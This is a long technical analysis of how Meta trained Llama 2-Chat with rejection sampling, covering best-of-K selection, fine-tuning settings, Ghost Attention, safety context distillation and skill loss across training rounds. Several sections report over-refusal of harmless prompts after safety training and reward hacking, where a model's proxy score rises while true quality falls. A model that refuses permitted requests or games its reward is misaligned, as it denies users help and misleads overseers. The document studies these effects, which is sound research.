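The estimate of 0.40 is too low if annotators make mistakes, because the 63.2% measures how often the reward model agrees with their choices, not how often it picks the better answer. Suppose that annotators pick the better answer 80% of the time and that their errors are independent of the reward model's. The reward model must then be right on 72% of pairs to agree with them on 63.2%. That raises ρ to 0.64 and the gain from best-of-10 to 0.98. The 80% is hypothetical, but Meta's annotators did often disagree. In Meta's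 later human evaluations of helpfulness, three people judged each comparison, and their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A difference in how the answers were sampled has the opposite effect. Meta's test pairs came from different model variants and temperatures, so they were probably easier to rank than answers from a single policy, and ρ would be lower for the single policy. Meta did not publish accuracy within a pool of K samples, so the size of this effect is unknown.

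Best-of-K depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, not on the size of the gaps between their scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-K. With methods such as PPO, however, a perfectly accurate reward model can produce worse results than a less accurate one. Pairwise accuracy, the figure Meta reported, is therefore a more direct guide to how well rejection sampling will work than to how well PPO will.

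### Over-optimisation at large K

In practice, average quality can fall as K grows, whereas if quality and score were jointly normal it would keep rising, only more slowly than the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by a turning point beyond which true reward declines while the reward model's score and the KL divergence continue to rise.

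Gao and colleagues measured the effect at OpenAI in 2022. Because human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and used these to select answers. The gold score rose and then fell, following

R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

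α describes the initial gain, and β describes the harm from further optimization. Gao and colleagues chose this form based on data with K up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with K up to 60,000.

By this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Since KL divergence grows with the logarithm of K, the score falls slowly as K increases past the peak. If the peak came at 30 samples, a developer would have to draw about 46,000 to lose the whole gain. Choosing a K somewhat above the best value therefore mainly wastes computing time.

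Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Meta had a larger reward model and far more comparisons than Gao and colleagues, which suggests that its turning point came at a larger K. But Meta's labels came from people, who disagree with one another, while the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that length is always good and give high scores to answers that are far too long. Such answers are rare, but among thousands of samples one is likely to appear and be chosen.

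Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a more precise account for tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. Best-of-K succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that the scores of right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w, with both groups normally distributed. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with K and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

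K* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

For example, if the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, the turning point K* is about 23. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.3, K* is about 260. A small change in the spread of wrong answers can therefore change K* by about a factor of ten.

Pairwise accuracy is also a poor guide to how well sampling works at large K. Going from one sample to two helps whenever a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. At large K, only the highest scores matter, and they have little effect on average accuracy. Meta's 63.2% accuracy is therefore good evidence that drawing a few answers helped, but weak evidence about drawing 100.

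Yano and colleagues tested the theory with six reward models on 2,878 pairs of model and problem in mathematics and programming, with 10,000 answers for each pair. Right answers had higher mean scores, but wrong answers often had larger variance, and together these lead to over-optimisation. They devised a rule that estimates K* from the scores alone and stops sampling early, after at least 32 answers. The rule improved accuracy and saved computation where accuracy was declining, but it didn't improve accuracy where more samples kept helping. Conversation is harder to analyse this way because most answers aren't simply right or wrong, although a reward model for dialogue can still overrate a few extreme answers.

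A developer with more preference data can safely choose from more answers per prompt (a larger K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among normally distributed options using noisy comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once the KL divergence exceeds log M, increasing K without adding comparisons brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

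Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For each amount of data, they found the K with the highest gold score. These peaks followed the predicted curve closely (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels). For the smallest reward model, however, a curve in log M without the square root fitted almost as well. The pattern persisted when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. Returns to data also diminish, because a 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

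Researchers still disagree about how good best-of-K is. Earlier theoretical work judged it by expected true reward and found it suboptimal. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) use win rate instead, arguing that expected reward may mean little when reward models learn only from comparisons. They prove that earlier alternatives to best-of-K are suboptimal by this measure. Best-of-K is still vulnerable to reward hacking, but they propose a variant that provably removes it while keeping the best possible statistical performance.

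Meta also limited the risk by dividing training into rounds. Gao and colleagues analysed repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, assuming that α and β stay constant and that the distances d add up across rounds. Under the same assumptions, their best-of-K formula gives a gold score of d(α − βd/n) after n rounds of equal size. The initial gain is unchanged, but the harm from over-optimisation is divided by n. This extension is an inference and assumes that every round uses a new reward model trained on current answers. It is consistent with Touvron and colleagues' suggestion that repeated updates helped prevent reward hacking, but Meta published no experiment that varied K in training.

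## Fine-tuning on the chosen answers

After selection, Meta trained on the prompts, each paired with its one chosen answer. Touvron and colleagues describe this step only as fine-tuning "similar to SFT", so the details have to come from their account of SFT, a side experiment on safety data, correspondence with two of the researchers, and a later Meta paper on code models.

### The loss

For a prompt x and a chosen answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, SFT minimises

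−Σ log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1)), summed over t = 1 to T.

Here π is the probability the policy assigns to the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. The sum excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write only the answers.

A token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one at 0.2 adds 1.61. The size of the gradient on a token's raw score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, is proportional to one minus the token's probability, or 0.1 and 0.8 here. Training therefore changes the model most on tokens in the chosen answer that it was unlikely to write.

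In rejection sampling, the model wrote the chosen answers itself, so most of their tokens were already fairly likely. If a typical token has a probability of 0.8 in the model's own answer and 0.5 in an annotator's, the loss per token is 0.22 on the model's answer and 0.69 on the annotator's. Training on its own answers therefore probably changes a model less than training on human text, although sampling at a high temperature weakens this effect by producing more unlikely tokens.

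One can also read the loss as a policy-gradient update, the kind used in reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the others.

### The published settings

For SFT, Meta used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Initial learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵, decreasing on a cosine schedule |
| Weight decay | 0.1 |
| Batch size | 64 sequences |
| Sequence length | 4,096 tokens |
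| Passes over the data | 2 |

To fill each sequence, Meta joined prompts and answers end to end, with a special token between each prompt and its answer.

Meta published no settings specifically for the rejection-sampling rounds. Lambert finds no clear training details for this step from any developer and thinks developers probably use slightly different settings than in the first SFT stage.

The best evidence that Meta kept its SFT settings is an experiment that varied the amount of safety data in the RLHF stage. Touvron and colleagues used about 0.9 million helpfulness samples and up to 0.1 million safety samples, and report following their SFT procedure for two passes. They do not say whether these samples were the chosen answers from an actual round.

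Even with identical settings, the training run would have been much longer. Each update covers 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 tokens, or about 330 examples if they average 800 tokens, as Meta's preference data did. At that length, two passes take about 170 updates for the 27,540 SFT examples and about 6,100 for a million examples.

The number of passes over the data may have varied between versions. Touvron and colleagues mention "a constant number of steps for each model" when discussing how training changes the best temperature. If they mean training steps, and if the dataset grew from version to version, then later versions made fewer passes over their data, but the remark is too brief to establish this.

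### Sampling before training

In online sampling, a developer samples K answers to each prompt in a small batch, trains the model on the best answers, and uses the updated model to answer the next batch. In offline sampling, a single checkpoint answers every prompt before training begins.

Meta's sampling was offline. Touvron and colleagues write that they sampled all the outputs from the initial policy to collect a new dataset before fine-tuning. A reader who found this unclear asked Louis Martin, one of the paper's lead authors, whether Meta had worked online. Martin replied that it had not, and that Meta sampled on its whole dataset with the same checkpoint, chose the best outputs, and then fine-tuned once on all of them. His reply appears, with his permission, on the paper's Hugging Face page.

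The paper also refers to "iterative model updates", which could mean several cycles of sampling and training within a version. A commenter on Raschka's article about RLHF inferred from the correspondence that each version involved exactly one cycle. Martin's word "once" supports this.

With offline sampling, the model is still learning at the end of training from answers that an earlier checkpoint wrote, even if it could now write better ones. But the developer gets a fixed dataset that it can inspect, filter, store and use to train other models. Meta reused its datasets in this way.

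Martin also explained that Meta reused every prompt from its reward-model training, mostly multi-turn dialogues between people and intermediate versions of the chat model. Meta added prompts from a few public preference datasets, but most of the gains came from its own data. The reader who had asked the questions contrasted this with InstructGPT, an earlier model trained with human feedback, for which OpenAI kept the prompts for each stage separate. Reusing prompts saves annotation work, but it meant that Meta's reward models were used to choose answers to prompts they had already been trained on. The candidate answers were new, which probably limited any harm.

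### What the "RLHF V5" dataset contained

*Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023), a paper on Meta's family of programming models built on Llama 2, gives the fullest public description of the resulting data. Meta trained the instruction-following versions of these models using the "RLHF V5" version of Llama 2's instruction data, which combines thousands of SFT examples with millions of rejection-sampling examples. Each example is a multi-turn dialogue, and the data covers both helpfulness and safety but includes few programming tasks. For the rejection-sampling examples, a reward model selected the output from "several generations", but the paper does not specify the value of K.

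Rozière and colleagues don't give the dataset's exact size, but their training run allows a rough estimate. It processed about 5 billion tokens, 8% of them from code and general text added to preserve the model's existing abilities. At most 4.6 billion tokens were therefore dialogue data, or about 5.8 million examples of 800 tokens. If the run covered the whole dataset at least once, and "millions" means at least two million, the dataset held roughly two to six million examples. Human-written answers would then make up at most about 1.4% of it, even if Meta included all 27,540.

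One chosen answer for each of Meta's 1.4 million preference prompts would give only 1.4 million examples, not several million. Prompts from public datasets could account for part of the difference, and chosen answers from earlier rounds, which Meta added in later versions, could account for the rest.

The ratio of helpfulness to safety data is also unknown, but it was about nine to one in the safety-data experiment. Touvron and colleagues trained six models on the same amount of helpfulness data and between 0% and 100% of the safety data. More safety data raised the average safety score and left the average helpfulness score about the same. It also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as one for a "Christmas crack" recipe. On 210 such prompts, the refusal rate rose from 15% to 27%. An average helpfulness score can therefore hide a problem that affects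 only certain prompts.

Rozière and colleagues used batches of 524,288 tokens, twice the size Meta had used for SFT. So Meta did not reuse all of its SFT settings even when it is known to have trained on this dataset.

### Which checkpoint each version started from

The model that generates the answers in a round can be different from the model trained on them. Touvron and colleagues state clearly that the newest chat model generated the answers, but they are much less clear about which model Meta then trained.

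In its discussion of temperature, *Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* describes the process as "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version". "Base model" normally means the pretrained model, which would mean that Meta discarded the previous version's parameters each time and kept only the answers that version had written. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes fine-tuning "our model" on the selected samples, which suggests that each version continued from the last. Martin's reply also suggests this, because he describes sampling from a checkpoint and then fine-tuning "the checkpoint".

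It is unclear from the wording alone which model the fine-tuning started from. Touvron and colleagues use "base model" loosely, at one point for a model before it receives additional safety training, so the term could also mean the SFT model. Martin was answering a question about when sampling took place, not about which model was the starting point.

Three other pieces of evidence favour a fresh start from the pretrained model:

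- In the safety-data experiment, Touvron and colleagues explicitly fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 model on about a million samples.
- The RLHF V5 dataset includes the original SFT examples. A model that had already trained on them would have less need to see them again, whereas a pretrained model would need everything in one dataset. Rozière and colleagues used the dataset in just this way, to turn code models without chat training into assistants.
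- Meta did something similar for the next generation. Thomas Scialom, who led this stage of training for both generations, told the podcast Latent Space that Llama 3's began with a new pretrained model and answers generated by Llama 2.

Most likely, the latest chat model wrote the answers and Meta trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them. The evidence is not conclusive, because a developer may repeat old examples to preserve skills, and an experiment does not have to follow the main procedure. This approach would differ from the usual recipe Lambert describes, in which the developer fine-tunes the same checkpoint that generated the answers.

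If each version continues from the last, it can retain skills that the new data does not exercise, but it can also retain unwanted habits. If each version instead starts from the pretrained model, it has only what it learned from pretraining and the current dataset, so the dataset's coverage matters more. The chosen answers would also be less probable under the pretrained model than under the chat model that generated them, which would weaken the advantage of training a model on its own text.

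### From the 70B model to the smaller ones

Meta sampled answers only from its largest chat model, which has 70 billion parameters (70B), and trained the smaller models on the chosen answers. Touvron and colleagues call this distillation, meaning the transfer of a larger model's abilities to a smaller one. The smaller models learned only from the text of the answers, whereas in some forms of distillation the smaller model learns to match the larger one's probabilities for every possible next token.

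Meta's stated aim was to pass on the larger model's abilities to the smaller ones. In his Latent Space interview, Scialom gave a similar reason for Llama 3, saying that a bigger model makes it possible to collect better data, which then improves the smaller models. Sampling offline probably also had a practical benefit, since Meta could generate and score one set of answers and use it for every model size.

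The case for a large sampler is stronger because the reward model is weak. Under the earlier assumptions about Meta's helpfulness reward model, choosing the best of ten answers raises quality by only about 0.6 standard deviations. If a larger sampler gives better answers on average, that improvement does not depend on the reward model.

When Meta had a more reliable check, it made the opposite choice and sampled from a small model. Rozière and colleagues had the 7B Code Llama model write tests and ten candidate solutions for each of about 52,000 programming questions. They ran the tests and kept the first solution that passed. This produced about 14,000 examples, which they used to train larger models as well. They found the 7B model more efficient for this than the 34B model, which could write fewer solutions per question with the same amount of computation. When a program can identify a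 good answer, many attempts by a small model can be worth more than a few by a large one. All ten solutions could also fail, leaving no example for that question, whereas Llama 2's selection always kept one answer per prompt.

Distillation can train a smaller model on facts it does not know. A 7B model trained on a 70B model's correct answer may learn the fact, but it may also learn to make confident statements without the knowledge to support them. Sampling from the 7B model itself would avoid this risk. Meta had guarded against a similar mismatch in knowledge by initializing its reward models from chat-model checkpoints.

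They left the effect of distillation for future work. Their results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, at least show no obvious damage. The scores are the percentages of answers that were both truthful and informative:

| Size | Pretrained Llama 2 | Llama 2-Chat | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.29 | 57.04 | 23.75 |
| 13B | 41.86 | 62.18 | 20.32 |
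| 34B | 43.45 | 67.20 | 23.75 |
| 70B | 50.18 | 64.14 | 13.96 |

All three smaller models gained more than the 70B model, and the 34B model ended up scoring higher than it. But these gains reflect all of chat training, and they measure how well a model avoids common misconceptions, not whether it knows obscure facts. A direct test would compare a 7B model trained on the 70B model's chosen answers with a 7B model trained on its own chosen answers. Meta published no such comparison, though the RAFT paper includes a distillation experiment.

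### Two related steps that change the prompt

Meta also sampled answers and fine-tuned on them to solve two narrower problems. In both cases, it added text to the prompt to get better answers, then removed some or all of that text for training. The general technique, called context distillation, trains a model to behave without certain instructions as it would with them.

| Step | Prompt during sampling | Selection | Prompt during training |
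|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Original prompt | Highest score among K answers | Original prompt |
| Ghost Attention | Instruction added to every user message | None reported | Instruction in the first turn only |
| Safety context distillation | Safety instruction added | Keep the new answer only if it scores higher than the original | Original prompt |

**Ghost Attention** was Meta's remedy for early RLHF versions that forgot an instruction after a few turns of conversation. Touvron and colleagues proceeded as follows:

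1. They took an existing multi-turn dialogue and attached an instruction to every user message, so that the model could not lose track of it.
2. They sampled from the latest RLHF model, whose answer was therefore likely to follow the instruction.
3. They removed the instruction from every turn except the first.
4. They fine-tuned on the result, with the loss set to zero for everything before the final turn.

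The last step is needed because the earlier assistant messages may not follow the instruction, and training on them would teach the model to ignore it. Touvron and colleagues present this step as a special fix, so ordinary training on multi-turn dialogues may have included the earlier assistant messages in the loss. They do not state this directly, and they are also vague about whether they resampled the earlier messages. Readers on the paper's Hugging Face page asked about the same point.

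The instructions combined hobbies, languages and public figures at random. Meta had Llama 2-Chat generate the lists of hobbies and figures, to avoid asking it to play someone it had never encountered. Half the time, Meta shortened the instruction, for example from "Always act as Napoleon from now" to "Figure: Napoleon."

Human evaluators then tested whether the model could still refer to a hobby or public figure from the first message. Without Ghost Attention, it succeeded 100% of the time at turn 2, 10% at turn 4, and never at turns 6 and 20. With Ghost Attention, it succeeded every time through turn 20. Meta did not report how many dialogues were tested, and the test used the same kinds of attributes as the training data. For new kinds of instruction, such as always answering in haiku, the paper gives only successful examples.

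For safety context distillation, Meta placed an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before an adversarial prompt, generated an answer, and fine-tuned the model to give that answer without the instruction. Annotators had also labelled prompts by type of risk, so Meta could add a template for answering each type. In the template for misinformation, Meta instructed the model to refute the false claim, provide evidence and suggest further sources. The general instruction raised safety scores, and the specific templates raised them further.

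The added safety instruction could also make answers worse. One user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are "fat and lazy". Without the instruction, the model said no and explained that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. With it, the model lectured the user about stereotypes and never explained the symbol. The technique also led to more refusals on harmless prompts, so Meta restricted it to adversarial ones. Even on those, it could make good answers worse.

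Meta therefore scored both answers with the safety reward model and kept the new one only if it scored higher than the original. This is close to best-of-K sampling with K = 2, except that the two answers come from different prompts. Touvron and colleagues found the technique most useful on prompts that the model had handled very badly. They do not specify whether Meta also trained on the original answer when it scored higher.

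This filter ignores helpfulness, which can conflict with safety. In one prompt from the safety-data experiment, the user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. A model trained without safety data accepted in character, scoring 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. The model trained with all the safety data declined and recommended respecting other people's tastes, scoring 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. A filter based only on safety scores would have kept the second answer. Meta therefore had to restrict the technique to adversarial prompts, a safeguard that depended on how well it could tell them from harmless ones.

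## Repeating the rounds: lost skills and how Meta recovered them

Each new version generated the candidate answers for the next round. Up to RLHF-V3, Meta selected answers only from the previous version's samples, so V3's samples all came from V2. The models improved overall, but Touvron and colleagues report that some abilities regressed. Their one example is that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems.

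Meta noticed the loss by reading the model's output and published no measurement of it, so we don't know how large it was or how many other skills declined too. The report of a loss is credible, since a developer gains little by inventing a failure.

### A better average with worse rhymes

Meta tracked progress across versions of Llama 2-Chat by comparing their answers with ChatGPT's on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts, using its own two reward models as judges. By this measure, Llama 2-Chat won more than half of the comparisons on both helpfulness and safety from V3 onwards, although V3 had become worse at rhyme.

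The two findings are compatible because rhymed poems make up only a small part of any general test. If 12 of the 584 helpfulness prompts, about 2%, had asked for a rhymed poem, and V3 had gone from winning half of these comparisons to losing all of them, its overall win rate would have fallen by one percentage point. The standard error of a win rate near 50% on 584 prompts is about two points, so nobody could have distinguished that drop from chance.

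These figures are even weaker evidence about rhyme because the reward models used as judges were similar to those that had picked the training answers. A quality missed during selection would probably be missed in the evaluation too. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may be biased towards Llama 2-Chat, and they repeated the final comparison with GPT-4 as judge. The latest version's lead shrank, but it still won more than 60% of the time. The overall progress was therefore probably real, although GPT-4's figure is also an average and could hide the loss of a skill such as rhyming.

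### Adding back answers from earlier rounds

For the versions after V3, Meta added top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds, including those used to train V1 and V2. Touvron and colleagues report that this improved performance considerably and resolved the earlier problems, but they give no specific figures. Comparing V3 with V4 would not isolate the effect of the older samples, because Meta also collected new comparisons and trained new reward models between versions.

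Touvron and colleagues liken the remedy to work in two 2019 reinforcement-learning papers without explaining the comparison. One, by Synnaeve and colleagues, concerns exploration by agents with a very large number of possible actions. The connection is easier to see in the other, by Vinyals and colleagues, which describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. An agent that trains only against its newest opponent can learn to beat that opponent while forgetting how to beat older ones. AlphaStar's agents therefore also played against saved copies of earlier agents, and more often against the copies that still beat them.

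AlphaStar and Llama 2-Chat both used earlier versions in training, but for different purposes. When an AlphaStar agent forgot how to counter an old strategy, it lost games to the saved copy that played it, and those losses pushed the agent to relearn the skill. Meta used answers from earlier Llama 2-Chat models as examples for the new model to imitate. This kept good rhymes in the training set but didn't show Meta whether the new model could still rhyme.

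### Three possible causes

Touvron and colleagues call for more research on forgetting and do not identify a cause. Fine-tuning may have overwritten the rhyming skill in the model's weights, the training set may have contained too few good rhymes, or the reward model may not have scored rhyming poems higher than unrhymed ones.

Overwriting could explain why V3 was worse than V2 only if V3 started from V2's weights. The evidence on starting checkpoints suggests that Meta instead trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model each time. If so, V3 had to learn to write poems for users largely from V2's answers, and it could not learn from rhymes that were missing from those answers. Missing examples therefore explain the regression better than overwriting does, but this is an inference that depends on another inference about the starting checkpoint.

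Meta reused the prompts from its reward-model training, so the data probably still contained requests for poems. If Meta was already doing this for V3, the early requests remained and only the answers had changed.

Training on old examples again is a standard treatment for overwriting, but it also fills gaps in a dataset. It would have helped with either problem, so its success does not show which one caused the lost skills.

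The safety-data experiment is more informative because all six models started from the same pretrained weights. As Meta added safety data, false refusals increased. For example, models trained on more of it became more guarded about a dessert called "sex in a pan". Meta did not count refusals made for good reasons, such as when a question was about events after the model's training data ends. Average helpfulness stayed steady, which Touvron and colleagues attribute to the large amount of helpfulness data.

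The false-refusal rate nearly doubled on harmless prompts that look dangerous, but on ordinary helpfulness prompts it was only about 0.05%, or one prompt in 2,000, even with all the safety data. If each of these refusals lowered a score from 1 to 0, the average would fall by 0.0005. Refusing too often is not a lost skill, but the experiment shows that changing the data alone can alter a narrow behaviour while barely changing the average score.

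The reward model could also have contributed by failing to correct losses that arose elsewhere. If it scored rhymed and unrhymed poems equally, rhymed poems would be selected about as often as the policy wrote them, so the scoring alone would not make them rarer. But suppose rhyme is hard to learn, and each version rhymes only 90% as often as the answers it trained on. After three rounds, the rate would be 73% of its starting level. A reward model that gave rhymed poems higher scores could offset this decline, because more of the poems selected from each set of K would rhyme.

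The most plausible explanation is that two of these causes combined, with V2 producing too few good rhymes and the reward model not favouring the ones it did produce. Meta could have tested this by counting rhymed poems among all of V2's samples and among the chosen ones. A low count in the samples would suggest a problem with the policy, while a much lower count among the chosen answers would suggest a problem with the reward model.

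### How repeated selection narrows the answers

The method itself causes some loss of variety. Let F(x) be the probability that a model's answer to a prompt scores below x. The best of K answers scores below x with probability F(x)^K. If the next model learned to match the distribution of these chosen answers exactly, and the reward model stayed the same, choosing the best of K again would make this probability F(x)^(K²). Three rounds of best-of-10 would have the same effect as a single round of best-of-1,000.

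The table below assumes normally distributed scores. The last column also assumes that half of the original model's poems rhyme and that the reward model has a small bias against them, scoring them 0.2 standard deviations lower on average than the others. Selection then multiplies the odds that a poem rhymes by approximately exp(−0.2m), where m is the mean score in the same row.

| Rounds of best-of-10 | Equivalent single selection | Mean score | Standard deviation | Poems that rhyme |
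|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | best of 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 42% |
| 2 | best of 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 38% |
| 3 | best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.35 | 34% |

The mean score rises in every round, while the spread falls by about two thirds and nearly a third of the rhymed poems disappear. The real effect for Llama 2-Chat was probably weaker, because Meta trained new reward models for each round, and these would not rank the remaining answers in quite the same way.

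In the same calculation, adding earlier answers so that all three rounds have equal shares gives a training set with a mean score of 2.43 and a standard deviation of 0.84. Compared with the third round alone, its gain in score is a quarter smaller and its spread is more than twice as large. But the share of rhymed poems rises only from 34% to 38%. If Meta's recovery was as large as Touvron and colleagues report, a reward model with a small bias against rhyme was probably not the main problem.

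Selection works differently when each answer is either right or wrong and the developer keeps every right one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that, among all distributions that contain only right answers, this filter produces the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original policy. If the next model reproduces that distribution exactly, filtering again removes nothing. Repeated best-of-K has no such stopping point, because each round still keeps only the highest-scoring of every K answers.

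Variety can still shrink in practice, because models do not reproduce their training data exactly and developers draw a limited number of samples. In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this on mathematics problems with Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. In each of nine iterations, the current model wrote 32 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained it for another 500 steps on those with the right final answer. They measured how often the model was right on a single attempt and how often at least one of 32 attempts was right. The second measure shows the range of problems the model can still solve.

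| Training method | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the original solutions | 17.0% | 60.8% |
| Nine iterations, selecting by final answer | 23.0% | 57.2% |
| The same, with a reward model for each solution step | 23.2% | 62.6% |
| Iterative selection over the whole problem set | 24.2% | 63.4% |
| B-STaR | 27.8% | 67.2% |

With selection by final answer, the model became more reliable but solved a narrower range of problems, and the variety of equations in its correct solutions fell sharply. V3's typical answers similarly improved while one of its skills declined. Zeng and colleagues suggest that filtering by the final answer alone favours similar lines of reasoning, while scoring each step preserved more variety.

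The fall from 60.8% to 57.2% is not strong evidence, though. All the scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 problems, so the difference would be 18 problems. Repeated selection can reduce a model's range, but it does not always do so. Zeng and colleagues also applied the same method to programming problems with a different model, and the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 43.5% to 45.8%. On mathematics, the version with longer iterations did not narrow the range. That version covers all the problems before each update, so it resembles Meta's rounds more closely.

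B-STaR adjusts the temperature and the minimum reward score before each iteration. It tries several settings on a small set of problems and chooses those that yield enough different correct solutions without many wrong ones. The chosen temperature rose from 0.5 in the first iteration to 1.1 in the fifth. Meta also found that the best temperature changed during training. A higher temperature may have helped V2 produce more varied poems, but that could not have helped if the reward model scored other poems higher than the ones that rhymed.

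### Falling skills and rising reward

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides closer evidence because it tested rejection-sampling fine-tuning itself. It studied the alignment tax, meaning the abilities that a model loses when developers train it on human preferences. The researchers fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on conversations, then ran ten iterations of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each iteration, the current model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model chose the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers trained the current model on those answers.

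As the reward rose, the model became steadily worse at translating French into English and at answering questions about a passage. Its score on common-sense questions first rose and then fell, so a check after the first few iterations would have suggested that training was helping. Each iteration was much smaller than one of Meta's rounds and continued from the previous weights. The results show that this method can overwrite skills, but they apply less directly to Llama 2-Chat if Meta restarted from the pretrained model.

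Lin and colleagues also compared several remedies:

- stopping training early
- penalising changes to the weights
- training only a small set of added weights
- penalising changes in the model's predictions
- averaging the weights from before and after preference training

All of these reduced forgetting, but they also lowered the reward. Averaging gave the best balance between the two in nearly all settings. A refined version averages different layers in different proportions. It also worked on Zephyr-7B-β, which was trained directly on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The model's win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its scores for reading, common sense and translation rose slightly.

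The remedy closest to Meta's was replay, which mixes old training data into the new. Lin and colleagues had 400 million tokens of preference-training data and added up to four times as much pretraining text. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The researchers attribute the worse results to the size of the pretraining data, which was 1.2 trillion tokens. Even the largest replay sample covered only about 0.1% of it, so some skills probably hardly appeared in the sample.

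Meta had an easier task. It replayed chosen answers to chat prompts, a much smaller body of text that very likely included poems by earlier versions of the model that still rhymed well. That may be why replay worked for Meta but had mixed results in this experiment. Meta's success is also weak evidence that replay can recover skills no chat prompt had asked for, since the earlier chosen answers would not demonstrate those skills.

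### Whether training on a model's own answers protects its skills

Recent studies suggest that a model forgets less when it trains on answers it has just written, known as on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model separately on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. For GRPO, they rewarded only success and did not penalise KL divergence. They measured forgetting with six unrelated benchmarks on subjects such as common sense, general knowledge and programming.

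They trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs, because training settings affect the balance between learning and forgetting. GRPO improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere. SFT reached similar levels only by losing older skills. This trade-off was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses.

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could explain this. It trains on the model's current answers, and it lowers the probability of bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the science questions. A method that sampled from the current model and trained only on the correct answers, which is the basic idea of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, preserved older skills about as well as GRPO. A method that learned from both good and bad answers from fixed outside sources caused about as much forgetting as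 SFT. The protection therefore came from training on the model's own current answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that on-policy methods are more robust to forgetting than SFT.

The amount of forgetting depended closely on how far training moved the model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance as the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model on prompts from the new task. A curve based on it fitted the forgetting with an R² of 0.96 in a small image-recognition experiment and 0.71 for the language models, where 1 is a perfect fit. The choice of algorithm mattered less than this distance. In the image experiment, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers used the correct labels closest to the model's original behaviour. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance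 of learning and forgetting.

Llama 2-Chat falls between the cases in these experiments. Its chosen answers came from a chat model, but Meta collected a whole dataset from one checkpoint before training. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test training on such outdated samples. They also cite earlier findings that larger models forget less, so the effect on a 70-billion-parameter model may have been smaller.

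Their result complicates the case against overwriting. If Meta restarted from the pretrained model, each version had to move from that model to the latest chosen answers, and repeated selection probably increased the distance in every round. Training V3 could then have damaged more of the pretrained model's knowledge of rhyme than training V1 had, even though V3 inherited nothing from V2. Adding answers from the early rounds would have shortened the distance, which would also fit the remedy's success. Missing examples are still the simpler explanation because they do not require any damage to the pretrained model's knowledge. There is no direct evidence from Llama 2-Chat for either explanation.

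### Checks that would catch a lost skill

Meta's main safeguard was having annotators compare each new version side by side with the previous one. The comparisons relied on human judgement and new prompts, so they could catch problems the reward model missed. But an overall win rate would hide a decline in rhyming ability, just as the comparison with ChatGPT did.

Sorting the comparisons by type of prompt would have made the check much more sensitive. The fifth weekly batch contained 49,375 comparisons. If 1% of them were for poetry prompts, and all of those compared V3 with V2, Meta would have had about 490 judgements on poetry. The standard error of the win rate would have been about 2.3 percentage points, so a win rate of 43% for V3 would have been clearly below 50%.

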